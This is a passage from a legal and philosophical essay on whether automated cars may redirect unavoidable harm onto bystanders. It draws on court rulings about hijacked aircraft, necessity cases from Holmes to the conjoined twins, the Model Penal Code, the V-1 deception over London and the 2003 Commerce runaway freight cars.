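The court heard evidence that a minister would rarely know what was happening on board. A pilots' association said that interceptors can get only so close to a suspicious plane, and that what their pilots learn is vague even in ideal weather. The hijackers' aims would usually remain speculation until the end. A cabin crew union added that messages have to pass from the cabin to the cockpit and then to the ground, while the situation may change within seconds.

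There would also be very little time. Lepsius estimates that the air force would need about fifteen minutes to be alerted and another fifteen to reach the plane, while an aircraft can cross Germany in an hour. He concludes that the law was largely symbolic. The Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Wyrok z dnia 30 września 2008 r* (2008), in which Poland's constitutional court ruled on a similar law, records the Polish defence minister's figures for an airliner flying toward Warsaw at 800 kilometres an hour. Fighters based nearby would need at least 20 to 25 minutes to intercept it. They would be too late if it came from the north or east. From other directions they would reach it 40 to 100 kilometres from its target, which leaves three to seven and a half minutes. The minister thought that reporting back, deciding and passing on the order would take about five minutes.

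The judges' objection would probably apply even to a machine with perfect sensors. They wrote that it was inconceivable for a statute to authorise the deliberate killing of innocent people in a hopeless situation, "especially when such uncertainties exist". "Especially" suggests that uncertainty made an already bad law worse, and the official summary at the head of the judgment does not mention it. Lepsius, however, thinks that the evidence about uncertainty did much to convince the judges. If uncertainty was the main reason for the ruling, better information would weaken the ruling, and a car's sensors can measure the distance to a pedestrian far more reliably than a minister can guess a hijacker's plans.

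### Attackers, drones and debris

The court did not think human dignity forbids shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or a plane with only attackers on board. It thought that holding attackers responsible for what they have chosen to do treats them as subjects, not objects. They can save themselves at any time by giving up the plan. If the authorities have misread their intentions, the people on board can show it by turning away or landing, so they bear the risk of a mistake.

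Germany recently used the exception for unmanned aircraft. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), a government bill published that December, lets the armed forces use weapons against drones to prevent an especially grave accident. The government proposed it because illegal drone flights over critical infrastructure had increased since Russia invaded Ukraine. Parliament adopted the bill unchanged on 26 February 2026 (Bundesrat, *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes*, 2026), and the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, let it pass on 6 March (Stemmler, *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik*, 2026). The 2006 judgment had barred the armed forces from using military weapons for this purpose, but in 2012 the full court relaxed that restriction for catastrophic emergencies and left its ruling on dignity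 unchanged.

The German rules come closest to the problem of redirecting harm when they address where a downed drone or plane will fall. Suppose a plane carrying only attackers is heading for a skyscraper, and the air force shoots it down over a suburb. The wreckage then threatens people whom the attack would have missed. The court said that the state must protect those people too, and that the minister must take them into account. Based on the evidence it had heard, the court said nobody should shoot if falling debris is certain to injure or kill people in a densely populated area.

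But the court did not treat the danger from debris as a reason to void the law, since pilots could sometimes shoot down such a plane without endangering anyone else, and the minister could assess each case. The new section on drones also has no separate rule about people below, and applies the Act's general requirement of proportionality. A ban on creating any appreciable new danger to an uninvolved person would therefore be stricter than Germany's rules for its own air defence.

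### Would the judgment protect a bystander?

A ban on redirecting harm might not apply to shooting down a hijacked plane. The court calls the passengers "uninvolved, innocent people", and they are uninvolved in the sense that they had no part in the crime. But they are already likely to die if the air force does nothing. Shooting the plane down destroys the threat together with the people trapped inside it, rather than redirecting the threat toward somebody new.

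On the court's reasoning, a pedestrian wholly outside the danger has the same protection against being killed by the state as a passenger does. The pedestrian might lose forty years of life and the passenger only four minutes, but the court refused to compare how much life each would lose. Equal protection would still be enough for a supporter of the ban, provided that the two cases are alike in other respects.

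The two cases differ in who acts, because the court was considering what public authority may do to people, and a car company is not the state. If parliament required all cars to swerve toward the smaller group, it would be authorising deaths by statute, much as it did in 2005. If it left the choice to manufacturers, the judgment would apply less directly, though the state would still have to consider its duty to protect anyone who might be hit.

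The two cases also differ in how certain the deaths are. Shooting down an airliner kills virtually everyone on board, while a swerving car's chance of killing the pedestrian might be four in five or one in fifty. A government that raises a speed limit can predict that more innocent people will die, and few would say that it treats them as mere objects. A deliberate swerve is more like shooting down the airliner if it is almost certain to kill somebody, and more like raising the speed limit if it slightly increases a pedestrian's risk. The judgment doesn't set a probability of death that separates the two.

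### The people on the ground

The people in the skyscraper are as innocent as the passengers, and the court noted that they typically cannot escape the attack. German constitutional law also recognises a duty to protect life, which the court developed in a 1975 ruling on abortion. Lepsius remarks that legal writers mostly welcomed such duties, citing Josef Isensee's 1983 book *Das Grundrecht auf Sicherheit* ("The Fundamental Right to Security") among other works. Otto Schily, the interior minister when the Aviation Security Act was passed, defended the Act by appealing to the duty to protect life. The strongest form of the argument is that ministers who decide not to shoot have also decided who will live. The people in the skyscraper could complain that the state let them die to avoid killing anyone itself.

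The court replied that the state usually has wide discretion over how to protect people but may use only constitutional means, and that the passengers also have a right to protection. In effect, it put the duty not to kill above the duty to rescue, as Foot did in 1967. It did not consider an exception like the one she later made for diverted dangers.

Lepsius welcomed the small role the duty to protect played in the judgment, and hoped the court would reduce it further. In his view the judges had denied parliament the right to make "tragic choices", so whoever has to act in such an emergency must do so without a law that approves the result beforehand. He also welcomed their treatment of dignity. Earlier cases had tied dignity so closely to life that the right to life became absolute, although parliament was supposed to be able to limit it. Lepsius had never found that convincing. He thought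 the hijacking judgment implicitly separated the two again, since the passengers won because of how the state treated them and not simply because they would die. If he is right, a law under which innocent people die need not violate dignity, which leaves a defender of the minimising rule some room to argue.

*Hijacked Airplanes* (2007), which draws on moral philosophy and criminal law, rejects the court's result. It concludes that a private person who brought down the plane would commit a criminal wrong, though the law should excuse him. State officials differ because they owe protection to the citizens on the ground, whose right to be protected conflicts with the passengers' right not to be killed. The article argues that appealing to rights cannot settle this conflict, and that officials may therefore save the greater number.

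If this is correct, a public authority's flood-control system might be allowed to sacrifice a few people to save many, even though a privately owned car may not. But the argument works only if the two rights are equally strong. The court thought that the right not to be killed came first, in which case there is no tie to break by counting lives. The article's conclusion will appeal mainly to people who already doubt that killing is worse than letting die.

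### Gas in a Moscow theatre

The European Convention on Human Rights has no clause like Germany's guarantee of dignity. Article 2 protects life and permits the state to cause a death only by force that is "absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to quell a riot or insurrection.

The European Court of Human Rights had to apply this to a rescue that killed many of the people it was meant to save. In October 2002, 41 Chechen rebels seized the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow and took more than 800 people hostage, according to The Moscow Times' *Strasbourg awards Dubrovka hostages 16m* (2011). After three days, special forces filled the building with knockout gas and stormed it. Ten children were among the 130 hostages who died in the theatre or later in hospital.

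In *Case of Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights found that the decision to storm the building and use gas did not violate Article 2. Survivors and relatives argued that the gas was a lethal weapon used indiscriminately on hostages and hostage-takers. The judges reasoned that the rebels had explosives that would probably have killed everyone in the main hall, and that the authorities could reasonably regard an assault as the "lesser evil". They thought the case differed from the German ruling because the gas, unlike a missile, was not supposed to kill and left the hostages a high chance of survival.

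Roughly one hostage in six died, so the "high" chance of survival was not close to certainty. The judges added that survival depended on how well the authorities organised the medical rescue, and they found that Russia had violated Article 2 in planning and carrying out that rescue and in its later investigation. The applicants said that Peru had considered using a similar gas in 1997 and had asked the United States for advice. The Americans replied that rescuing 400 hostages this way would require 1,000 doctors on hand.

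*Finogenov* shows that the probability of death can matter in European human rights law, which supports letting machines compare risks. But it does not show that a state may move a danger onto outsiders, because the explosives already endangered every hostage and each of them stood to gain from the rescue. A supporter of the ban could accept the whole decision and still object to a car that swerves toward a pedestrian, who gains nothing.

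Article 2 is difficult to apply to such a car. A brake failure is not unlawful violence, an escape or a riot, so a law that ordered the car to kill one person would not fit any of the listed exceptions. But the Convention also requires states to take feasible steps against serious risks to life that they know about, and a law that forbade the swerve would leave the larger group to die. One can therefore read Article 2 as neither forbidding nor requiring a rule that minimises deaths, which leaves each state some freedom to choose. This reading is persuasive when the swerve raises somebody's risk only a little, but much less so when the pedestrian is almost certain to die, because the state would then have ordered something very close to a killing for a purpose that Article 2 does not list. Only a new judgment from the European Court could settle the matter.

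### Poland and the officials who act anyway

The Polish law of 2004 was vaguer than the German one. It allowed the authorities to destroy a civil aircraft that was being used unlawfully, particularly for a terrorist attack, if state security required it. The head of Poland's Supreme Court challenged the law, pointing out that officials could in theory sacrifice the passengers to protect something less valuable than human life. He also argued that nobody may rank lives by their number or by their chance of survival. In 2008 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck the provision down for violating the rule of law, human dignity and the right to life. Clearer drafting might have met his first objection, but probably not his objection to ranking lives.

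According to *Trybunał Konstytucyjny a terroryzm*, an analysis of the Polish court's reasoning, the court said that the authorities could still rely on self-defence if only bombers were on board, and on the law of necessity if there were innocent passengers. The German judges declined to say how criminal law should treat a minister who gave the order to shoot without a valid statute. In both countries, then, an official who shoots down an airliner may still have a defence in court, even though parliament cannot give him permission beforehand.

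## Does the law of necessity protect someone who turns a danger onto another person?

In 1608 an English court heard a dispute about a barge that had nearly sunk in a storm. To save the people on board, a passenger had thrown cargo into the water, including a box containing £113 that belonged to another passenger, Mouse. Mouse sued and lost, because the other man had acted out of necessity. The Polish judges who struck down the law on hijacked aircraft had this kind of defence in mind when they said that officials who shot down an airliner might still be able to defend themselves in court.

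The necessity defence protects a person who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. *Homicide by Necessity* (Cohan, 2006) lists the conditions American courts usually require. The defendant must have chosen the lesser of two evils, faced an imminent harm, reasonably expected the act to prevent it, and had no lawful alternative. The defendant's own negligence must not have caused the emergency, and the legislature must not have ruled out the defence.

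Lawyers disagree about whether necessity is a justification, meaning the act was not wrong, or an excuse, meaning the act was wrong but the person is not to blame. Self-defence is a justification and insanity is an excuse. Either one leads to an acquittal, so the distinction may not matter to the defendant, but it does matter to others. An excuse covers only the person who has it, but as Cohan points out, an act that is justified for one person is justified for anyone in the same circumstances, so a stranger may help with it.

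The difference also matters to the victim, because the law does not generally let people use force against a justified act. If a bystander is justified in turning a trolley toward the man on the side track, the man's friends may have no right to pull the bystander away from the switch. Kamm thought the man could resist even a permissible diversion. The law can more easily let him resist if it merely excuses the bystander.

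### Sailors who killed to survive

In April 1841 the American ship *William Brown* struck an iceberg on its way from Liverpool to Philadelphia, and 41 people crowded into a leaking longboat. The next night, in heavy rain and with ice nearby, the crew started throwing passengers into the sea to lighten the boat. They tried to spare women and married couples, drew no lots, and threw out no sailors. Sixteen passengers died, and a passing ship rescued everyone else the following day. Prosecutors charged only one sailor, Alexander Holmes, because he was the only crew member they could find in Philadelphia, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Henry Baldwin, United States v. Holmes (1842)*.

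In *United States v. Holmes*, Justice Baldwin told the jury that necessity can make a killing lawful. He said that two people who owe each other no special duty may fight over a plank that will hold only one of them. But sailors are paid to face the dangers of the voyage, so those not needed to work the boat had no right to save themselves by sacrificing passengers. Baldwin thought drawing lots was the fair way to choose among people in equal positions, if there was time. The jury convicted Holmes of manslaughter and recommended mercy. Baldwin sentenced him to six months of solitary confinement at hard labour and a $20 fine, and the authorities later remitted the penalty.

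Holmes's lawyer had objected that nobody could cast lots at midnight in a sinking boat. A computer could do it in a fraction of a second, but Baldwin's lottery still wouldn't suit cars, because he meant it for people who already shared a danger. A pedestrian on the pavement is more like someone standing on the shore. Baldwin's ranking of passengers above sailors also leaves open what a carrier may do to outsiders to protect its passengers.

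English judges were less willing to accept necessity as a defence to killing. When the yacht *Mignonette* sank in July 1884, three men and a boy were left in an open boat with little food. On the twentieth day, Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens killed the boy, Richard Parker, for food. A ship rescued the survivors four days later. In *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens*, five judges of the Queen's Bench Division held that this was murder. Lord Coleridge asked who was to judge such a necessity, and how anyone could measure the comparative value of lives. The men who stood to gain from the killing had decided that it was necessary, and they had chosen "the weakest, the youngest, the most unresisting". They were sentenced to death, but the Crown commuted the sentence to six months in prison.

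*Dudley and Stephens* is a poor guide to redirecting harm, though lawyers often cite it against any sacrifice of one life for several. Dudley and Stephens needed Parker's body, just as the surgeon in Transplant needs his patient's organs. Someone can therefore consistently think that the two men were murderers and that a bystander may turn the trolley. Coleridge's worry about who judges the necessity is more relevant. A car company that wrote a rule always protecting its own customers would be judging a necessity from which it profits. A rule that counted everybody equally would be less open to that objection.

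A century later, in *R v Howe & Bannister* (1987), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that duress, or acting under threat, is no defence to murder, which in England carries a mandatory life sentence. Two young men had taken part in a fatal attack on a seventeen-year-old after an older man, Murray, told them that they would otherwise get similar treatment. Another member of the group strangled the victim. The next night Murray ordered the two to strangle a second victim, and they did.

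In explaining the ruling, Lord Hailsham saw no relevant difference between duress, where the pressure comes from a person's threats, and necessity, where it comes from circumstances. Lord Mackay said it seemed repugnant to recognise in anyone the right to choose that one innocent person should be killed rather than another. Taken literally, his words would also condemn a bystander who turns a trolley. But neither Howe nor Bannister was trying to reduce the number of deaths, so the Lords did not have to consider a case in which someone was.

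### The conjoined twins

In September 2000 three judges had to decide whether surgeons could separate conjoined twins, whom the court called Jodie and Mary. Mary had almost no working lung tissue and a heart that did very little, and Jodie's heart kept her alive by pumping blood to her through a shared artery. The strain on Jodie's heart would probably kill both twins within months. Surgery would give Jodie a good chance of a fairly normal life, but Mary would die within minutes after the surgeons cut the artery. The parents, devout Roman Catholics, refused consent.

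Sir Henry Brooke, one of the judges in the case, says in *My Talk about the Conjoined Twins case* (2015) that nobody had considered the difficulties in criminal law until the judges raised them on the first day of the appeal. English law treats a person as intending a death if he knows that his act is virtually certain to cause it. The surgeons would intend to kill Mary on that test, and after *Howe* necessity seemed to be no defence to murder.

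All three judges allowed the operation, but for different reasons. Lord Justice Ward thought that the doctors could defend Jodie against Mary, who was innocently killing her. He compared the situation to stopping a six-year-old boy who was firing a machine gun at his classmates. Lord Justice Robert Walker held that Mary's death would not be the purpose of the surgery. Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity, and in the Court of Appeal's *Re A (Conjoined Twins)* (2001) he took three conditions from the Victorian judge Sir James Stephen:

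- the act is needed to avoid "inevitable and irreparable evil";
- it goes no further than is reasonably necessary for that purpose;
- the harm it causes is not disproportionate to the harm it avoids.

The surgeons operated that November, and Mary died. Jodie went home with her parents the following June.

Taken alone, these conditions would allow many diversions. Turning a trolley away from five people and toward one seems to satisfy all of them. But the judge also had to explain why the surgeons were different from Dudley and Stephens. He said that Mary was "self-designated for a very early death", so nobody had to pick a victim. He thought the same would be true of an out-of-control aircraft running out of fuel as it approached a town, because bringing it down on waste ground would only hasten the deaths of the people inside. Five years later, the German judges who ruled on hijacked aircraft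 rejected the idea that a life counts for less when little of it remains.

The judgment also discusses the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* at Zeebrugge in 1987. Dozens of people in the water could escape only by a rope ladder, and a young man frozen by cold or fear had been blocking it for at least ten minutes. An army corporal told others to push him off, and nobody saw him again. No one was prosecuted. The legal scholar John Smith thought a judge could distinguish this from *Dudley and Stephens*, because the man on the ladder had in effect selected himself as the one to die and was stopping others from reaching safety.

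Mary and the man on the ladder were endangering other people, however innocently, and the people in the aircraft were going to die whatever anyone did. A pedestrian on the pavement is neither endangering anyone nor already certain to die. *Re A* shows that English law can permit a deliberate killing to save a life, but it gives little support to anyone who brings an outsider into danger.

Some critics think the judges went too far even in the twins' case. *The greater good* argues that the judges gave too much weight to preserving life, and that principles such as human rights and democracy should guide the doctrine instead. Judges may endanger democracy when they justify acts that the criminal law forbids. The objection would be stronger against a car company that made a similar exception for itself.

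### Passing a danger on

Two older civil cases are closer to the trolley problem, because in each someone allegedly protected himself at another person's expense. In *Scott v Shepherd* (1773), Shepherd threw a lit firework into a crowded market house, where it landed on a gingerbread stall. A man named Willis picked it up and threw it away to protect himself and the goods. It landed on Ryal's stall, and Ryal threw it on again. It then hit Scott in the face and put out one of his eyes.

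Scott sued Shepherd and won. The majority thought Willis and Ryal had acted under compulsion, so the injury still counted as Shepherd's direct act. William Blackstone dissented because he thought the two men had acted freely, and that Scott should have brought a different type of action against Shepherd. Scott had not sued Willis or Ryal, so the court did not have to decide whether they owed him anything. But the majority's reasoning sounds much more like an excuse than a justification, since nobody argued that saving gingerbread was worth the loss of an eye.

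*Laidlaw v. Sage* (1899) began when a man carried a bag of dynamite into the New York office of the financier Russell Sage and demanded $1.2 million. William Laidlaw, a clerk who had come in on business, said Sage had moved him into the path of the blast as a shield. Sage denied it. The explosion killed the bomber and badly injured Laidlaw, and a jury awarded Laidlaw damages.

New York's highest court overturned the verdict, holding that Laidlaw had not shown that he would have escaped injury if Sage had left him where he was. This is a dispute about the baseline, since Sage did not bring Laidlaw into danger if the bomb would have hurt him just as badly anyway. The court also held that the law does not treat an instinctive act in sudden danger as voluntary. That reasoning might protect a driver who swerves in panic, but a car's planner follows a rule that somebody chose earlier.

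For a driver who has time to choose, the closest authorities are examples in textbooks. Stephen mentioned a ship that could avoid hitting another ship only by running down a small boat. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, whom the Court of Appeal quoted at length, imagined a pilot whose engine fails. Williams thought it would be praiseworthy to come down in a street, killing or injuring a few pedestrians, rather than in a crowded sports stadium. The pilot doesn't want to kill anyone and is only minimising "the slaughter that you are bound to do one way or the other".

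This is almost exactly Foot's argument about the tram driver, and it is the best support for the minimising rule in these English authorities. The pedestrians in the street would have been safe if the pilot had come down in the stadium, yet Williams saw no difficulty with the pilot's choice. If a car with failed brakes is in the pilot's position, the same reasoning would allow it to swerve. But a textbook example does not bind courts, and a judge could distinguish a pilot's decision in the air from a manufacturer's decision years earlier.

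### A flood, a town and a farm

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures, allows the necessity defense more broadly than the English cases do. Section 3.02, which makes no exception for killing, justifies conduct that a person believes is necessary to avoid a harm, if that harm is greater than the one that the law they broke is meant to prevent.

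Its official commentary gives the example of someone who breaches a dike, knowing the water will flood a farm, because there is no other way to save a whole town. If the people in the farmhouse drown, he can argue that the law of homicide exists to save lives and that he has saved more than he took. Each life counts equally, so "the numerical preponderance in the lives saved" should justify the act. The farm family are uninvolved in the strictest sense, since the flood would otherwise have missed them. The commentary therefore rejects a ban on redirecting harm, at least for human beings, and its example resembles real decisions about rivers.

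Its drafters became slightly more cautious over time. Cohan notes that a 1958 draft said the numbers established "an ethical and legal justification", while the final commentary mentions only a legal one. The commentary also discusses a mountaineer who cuts the rope holding a fallen companion, and supposes that most people approve of a net saving of lives "if the choice among lives to be saved is not unfair". That condition could matter a good deal. In the flood example, where people live determines who is harmed, and one could ask whether the choice would still be fair if officials always flooded the same poor farms.

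Legislatures have mostly declined to follow the commentary. According to Cohan, no state had adopted the Code's approach by 2006. Kentucky's necessity statute excluded intentional homicide, and Missouri's excluded murder. Wisconsin allowed necessity to reduce first-degree intentional homicide to second-degree. Most statutes did not address the question, and courts that had to decide it applied the common law and refused the defence.

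The refusal applies to intentional killing, not to every death. In *People v. Maher* (1992), a driver speeding away from a man he thought was reaching for a weapon hit and killed a pedestrian. New York's highest court held that he was entitled to have the jury consider whether the emergency justified his speeding. He had moved a danger from himself to a stranger, but he did not intend to kill anyone.

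A car's planner could choose manoeuvres on either side of this line. Under the English test, a person who knows that his act is virtually certain to cause serious injury intends that injury, and that intention is enough for murder if the victim dies. A pedestrian with a four-in-five chance of being killed is almost sure to be seriously hurt, so a human driver who deliberately swerved into her might well be guilty of murder. A manoeuvre that gave her a one-in-fifty chance of injury would not meet the test. Necessity is therefore most doubtful as a defence in the simplified dilemmas that philosophers discuss, and easier to invoke for the small transfers of risk in ordinary driving.

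### The German answer

The German Criminal Code puts the two kinds of necessity in separate sections. Section 34 justifies an act that averts a present danger, but only if the danger cannot be avoided in any other way and the interest protected substantially outweighs the one harmed. Section 35 excuses someone who commits an unlawful act to save himself, a relative or another person close to him from a danger to life, limb or liberty, unless he can be expected to bear the danger, for instance because he caused it.

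Most German lawyers think section 34 can never justify killing an uninvolved person, even to save a greater number of people. In their view, five lives do not substantially outweigh one, because each life already has the highest value the law recognises.

German scholars were discussing the trolley problem long before Foot. Josef Kohler wrote about a driver's version in 1915, and in 1951 Hans Welzel described a runaway goods wagon rolling down a steep line toward a full passenger train standing at a station. A railwayman diverts the wagon onto a siding, knowing it will kill several workers there, and it does. Section 34 of the German Criminal Code does not justify his act if lives cannot be offset against each other, and section 35 does not excuse him either, because the passengers are strangers to him. Yet few people would want to send him to prison. Many German scholars therefore accept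 an excuse that is not in the Code, under which a person who kills in a desperate conflict to save more people acts unlawfully but is not to blame.

This treats the workers better than the Model Penal Code does. Since the railwayman's act is unlawful, they may use force to keep him away from the points. But if they arrive too late and send the wagon back toward the train, they would need an excuse of their own, because they cannot claim self-defence against passengers who are not attacking them.

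The drawback is that the law gives the railwayman poor guidance. If he had time to telephone a lawyer, she would have to tell him that he must not switch the points, but that a court might well not punish him if he did. That advice may be tolerable for a frightened man with ten seconds to act, but it is much harder to see how an engineer designing an AI agent should use it.

### Can a designer rely on necessity?

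A court grants an excuse after the fact, when it would be unfair to blame a person for what he did under pressure. An engineer who writes a rule for emergencies is not under that pressure, since she writes it perhaps years before the crash and can consult colleagues and lawyers. She is not saving herself or her family, so section 35 does not apply, and it is doubtful that she faces the desperate conflict that excuses Welzel's railwayman. The car has no fear or conscience that could justify an excuse. Excuses might still protect a passenger who seizes the wheel, but a manufacturer cannot base a policy on them.

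A manufacturer that wants its cars to redirect harm therefore needs a justification. Having time to plan does not rule one out. The surgeons in Manchester had weeks to prepare, and the Court of Appeal held that the principle "is one of necessity, not emergency". But Stephen had warned that cases in which people may break the law "cannot be defined beforehand", and that a jury had to judge them afterwards. He feared that people would be too ready to believe that an exception applied to them. The court answered that operations like this one would be very rare and that doctors could nearly always ask a court first. A car cannot do that before it swerves. Somebody could ask a court or a parliament to approve the car's rule in advance, but the rule would have to define the cases that Stephen thought could not be defined beforehand.

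The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio has tried to draw such rules from existing law. He agrees that an excuse based on human weakness could not cover programmed behaviour, but he thinks *Re A* proves that necessity can also be a justification. He imagines a pile-up on a high bridge. A car carrying only a toddler is about to send every vehicle into a canyon, and an automated car can prevent this only by ramming the toddler's car over the edge. The toddler will die in any case and is innocently endangering the others, like Mary in *Re A*. Santoni de Sio suggests that the law might permit a programmer to design the automated car to do this.

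He concludes that a vehicle should not be programmed to systematically hit people who become involved only because of the vehicle's decision. He bases this on *Dudley and Stephens*, the right to life and the difficulty of comparing lives. His position is very close to a ban on redirecting harm, but he would let cars damage property to save lives. He also thinks that a public authority, preferably an elected one, should make the rules.

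His case for protecting outsiders relies heavily on a precedent that does not fit. *Dudley and Stephens* concerned men who killed a boy to eat him, and the pilot and ship examples suggest that lawyers may view someone steering a vehicle differently. His rules can also conflict. He says a car should not target a pedestrian if it could hit another vehicle instead, because drivers bring a dangerous machine onto the road. But if the car is heading for a pedestrian and the other vehicle is passing safely in the next lane, that vehicle's occupants would be involved only because of the car's decision. He needs to say which meaning of "uninvolved" takes priority.

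Keeling's objection is more general. Santoni de Sio turned to the law because philosophers could not agree, but the disagreement remains because his rules depend on the right to life and the impossibility of comparing lives, which utilitarians do not accept as reasons. The objection is fair if the aim is to get philosophers to agree. It matters less to a legislature, which routinely passes laws without unanimous consent.

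Keeling proposes a narrower principle that he hopes everyone can accept. Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient if no alternative would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. He argues that when harm is unavoidable and exactly one available outcome is efficient, a designer is justified, other things being equal, in programming the car to bring it about. If *h*ᵢ(*a*) is the harm to person *i* when the car takes action *a*, this amounts to:

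> *a* is justified if, for every alternative *b* and every person *i*, *h*ᵢ(*a*) ≤ *h*ᵢ(*b*), and each *b* is strictly worse for someone

In Keeling's example, an automated car comes round a blind bend and meets a speeding driver. If it brakes, its passenger and the driver will probably both die, but if it swerves off the road, only its passenger will. The passenger loses nothing by the swerve, so it is justified. He thinks this explains *Re A*, where Mary would die either way, and *Dudley and Stephens*, where killing any one of the four would have saved the others and no outcome was best for everybody.

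Keeling's principle does not settle the case that divides the two camps. When a car with failed brakes must hit either two people on the road or one on the pavement, holding its course is worse for the two and swerving is worse for the one, so neither action passes the test. No action can pass if it harms someone whom another available action would leave unhurt. But failing the test does not make an action unjustified, because Keeling offers only a sufficient condition for justified harm. Supporters of the ban and of the minimising rule could therefore both accept his principle and still disagree.

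It doesn't quite fit *Re A* either. Without surgery Mary might have lived for several more months, and two of the three judges held that the operation was not in her best interests. Strictly, then, the operation was better for one twin but worse for the other. Keeling can call the outcomes equal for Mary only by ignoring the months she lost. Most people may be willing to ignore the second or two lost by the passenger on the blind bend, but the German constitutional court would not ignore a loss of even minutes.

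Neither proposal gives a manufacturer a dependable justification for swerving toward a pedestrian who would otherwise be safe. The company could cite Williams's pilot and the commentary to the Model Penal Code, but it could not be sure that a court would extend them to a decision made in an office. A statute that permitted the swerve in advance would give it a stronger defense, though in Germany such a statute would face the same objection as the law on hijacked aircraft.

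## How have real decisions to divert danger been judged?

Officials have faced choices very similar to the invented cases of Williams's pilot and the Model Penal Code's flooded farm. In 1944 British intelligence staff tried to draw German flying bombs away from central London and toward its south-eastern suburbs. In 2003 railway managers in California steered runaway freight cars onto a side track near people's homes. In 2011 the US Army blew open a levee, flooding farms in Missouri to protect a small city in Illinois.

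### Flying bombs over London

Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs, an early kind of cruise missile, at London in June 1944. Its engineers needed to know where the bombs were landing to correct their aim. Britain censored its newspapers and German aircraft could not safely photograph the city, so the engineers asked their spies. *London Under Attack* (Burri, 2016) explains that many of those spies were by then double agents working for Britain, and the British had to decide what the agents should report.

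The bombs were falling short, landing on average in Dulwich, about four miles south-east of Charing Cross station, which the British thought was the target. Sir Samuel Findlater Stewart, who chaired a committee on home defence, suggested that the agents report a misleading selection of real explosions so that the Germans would think they were overshooting and shorten the range. This would move the attack about six miles further out, where fewer people lived.

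Officials estimated that this would save 1,600 lives a month compared with keeping the attack centred on Dulwich. If the Germans learned the truth and corrected their aim to Charing Cross, about 500 more people would die each month than at present. The figures came from a report by Duncan Sandys, whose constituency, Norwood, was in south London.

The military chiefs provisionally approved the plan but thought ministers should decide, because civilian lives were at stake. On 28 July the War Cabinet, meeting without Churchill, rejected the plan. Ministers held that "it was not for the Government to authorise action" that would bring heavier casualties to parts of south London, and thought their position would be "indefensible" if the public found out. Sefton Delmer, who worked for British intelligence, later wrote that Herbert Morrison, the minister of home security, had asked what right they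 had "to act as God". Delmer was repeating an account that had filtered down to the deception staff, so the words may not be Morrison's.

Ministers told the staff to confuse the Germans instead. Findlater Stewart replied that this would not work, because the Germans would calculate an average from whatever the agents sent. On 15 August, with Churchill present, the War Cabinet partly relented. It allowed the agents to encourage the Germans to believe that they did not need to lengthen their range, and allowed the staff to strengthen that belief "within limits". The military chiefs avoided consulting ministers again. General Ismay wrote the following January that they had got their "fingers badly burnt".

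The ministers were more than bystanders, because they didn't order the agents to stay silent, and any report the agents sent might have influenced where the bombs fell. Burri points out that confusing the Germans could also have killed people who would otherwise have lived. She thinks a better reason for the ministers' reluctance was the government's duty to protect all its citizens equally, since redirecting the bombs would have made one part of London suffer most of the attack. She considers this reason real but too weak. Redirecting promised to save far more lives, and confusing the Germans would not have protected everyone equally either, because it would only have made the victims harder to predict. Burri (2020) concludes in a later article, *Why moral theorizing needs real cases*, that redirecting the bombs could have been part of the morally best response.

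The government had fewer qualms about stationing guns and barrage balloons in the countryside south-east of London, although a bomb brought down there could kill someone it would otherwise have flown over. Burri's concern with equality can explain the difference. People there took on a small share of a danger that still fell mostly on Londoners, whereas the deception would have concentrated the danger on one group. If that distinction is right, it supports limiting how much danger a system may shift onto anyone, which is weaker than a ban.

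Historians disagree about whether the deception changed where the bombs fell. Evans and Delaney, in *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*, mapped the 2,420 that hit the London region and concluded that it made no significant difference. They place the average point of impact for the main attack in Dulwich, where it had been in June, and note that German officers later said they had not changed their aiming points. Other accounts put the average in Beckenham, several miles further out. Even if the average point of impact never moved, the agents may have saved lives by stopping the Germans from correcting their aim. But the figure of 1,600 lives a month is a forecast made in 1944, not a count of the people the deception saved.

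### Runaway freight cars in Commerce

On 20 June 2003, 31 freight cars, most carrying lumber, rolled out of a siding at Montclair, about 30 miles east of Los Angeles. Two Union Pacific crews had left the handbrakes off, and one crew had then released the air brakes. Federal investigators reconstructed the next 25 minutes in the NTSB's *Railroad Accident Brief*.

The dispatchers at first expected the cars to coast to a stop because they did not know that the main line ran downhill. An engineer asked whether he should chase the cars with his locomotives, but the chief dispatcher feared a collision and decided to wait. Experts later agreed that the only real chance had been to catch the cars before they left the yard, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rail Yard Was Only Shot to Stop Runaway Train*.

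Once the managers understood that the cars might not stop, every route seemed to have something dangerous on it. A branch line crossed tracks used by fast passenger trains. A 93-car train with tank cars of liquefied petroleum gas and chlorine residue stood on one main track. A crew was working on another main track, with a fuel depot beyond. If the cars stayed on their current track, they would run toward Los Angeles and a commuter train that managers believed was about two miles past the city of Commerce.

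That left House Track No. 4, an empty side track in Commerce. Its entry switch was safe only up to 15 miles an hour, so the managers knew that the cars would probably derail there. The chief dispatcher hoped that the wreck would stay on railway land, which was unusually wide at that point. At 11:50 he gave the order, saying "there's no place else to go", and the general superintendent agreed a minute later. The cars, which had reached a calculated 95 miles an hour, arrived at 11:58, and 28 of them derailed. Four left railway land and struck houses. The crash destroyed three homes and damaged five. Thirteen people suffered minor injuries, and nobody died.

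No one had warned the residents. Supervisors told investigators that they were still gathering information because they did not know whether the cars would stop, reverse or derail. Even after the order, there were eight minutes in which police might have cleared some of the nearest houses.

Union Pacific gave two defenses of the decision that are hard to reconcile. One spokesman, in the Associated Press' *Workers Diverted Runaway Cars Near L.A.* (2003), called it the last chance to derail the cars before they reached downtown Los Angeles. But the company's litigation manager told the Associated Press that nobody had believed the cars would derail where they did, and that workers had expected them to derail four miles further on. The federal findings contradict his account. He also promised that the company would reimburse the city and the Red Cross for helping residents, according to a report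 carried by BLET, the locomotive engineers' union.

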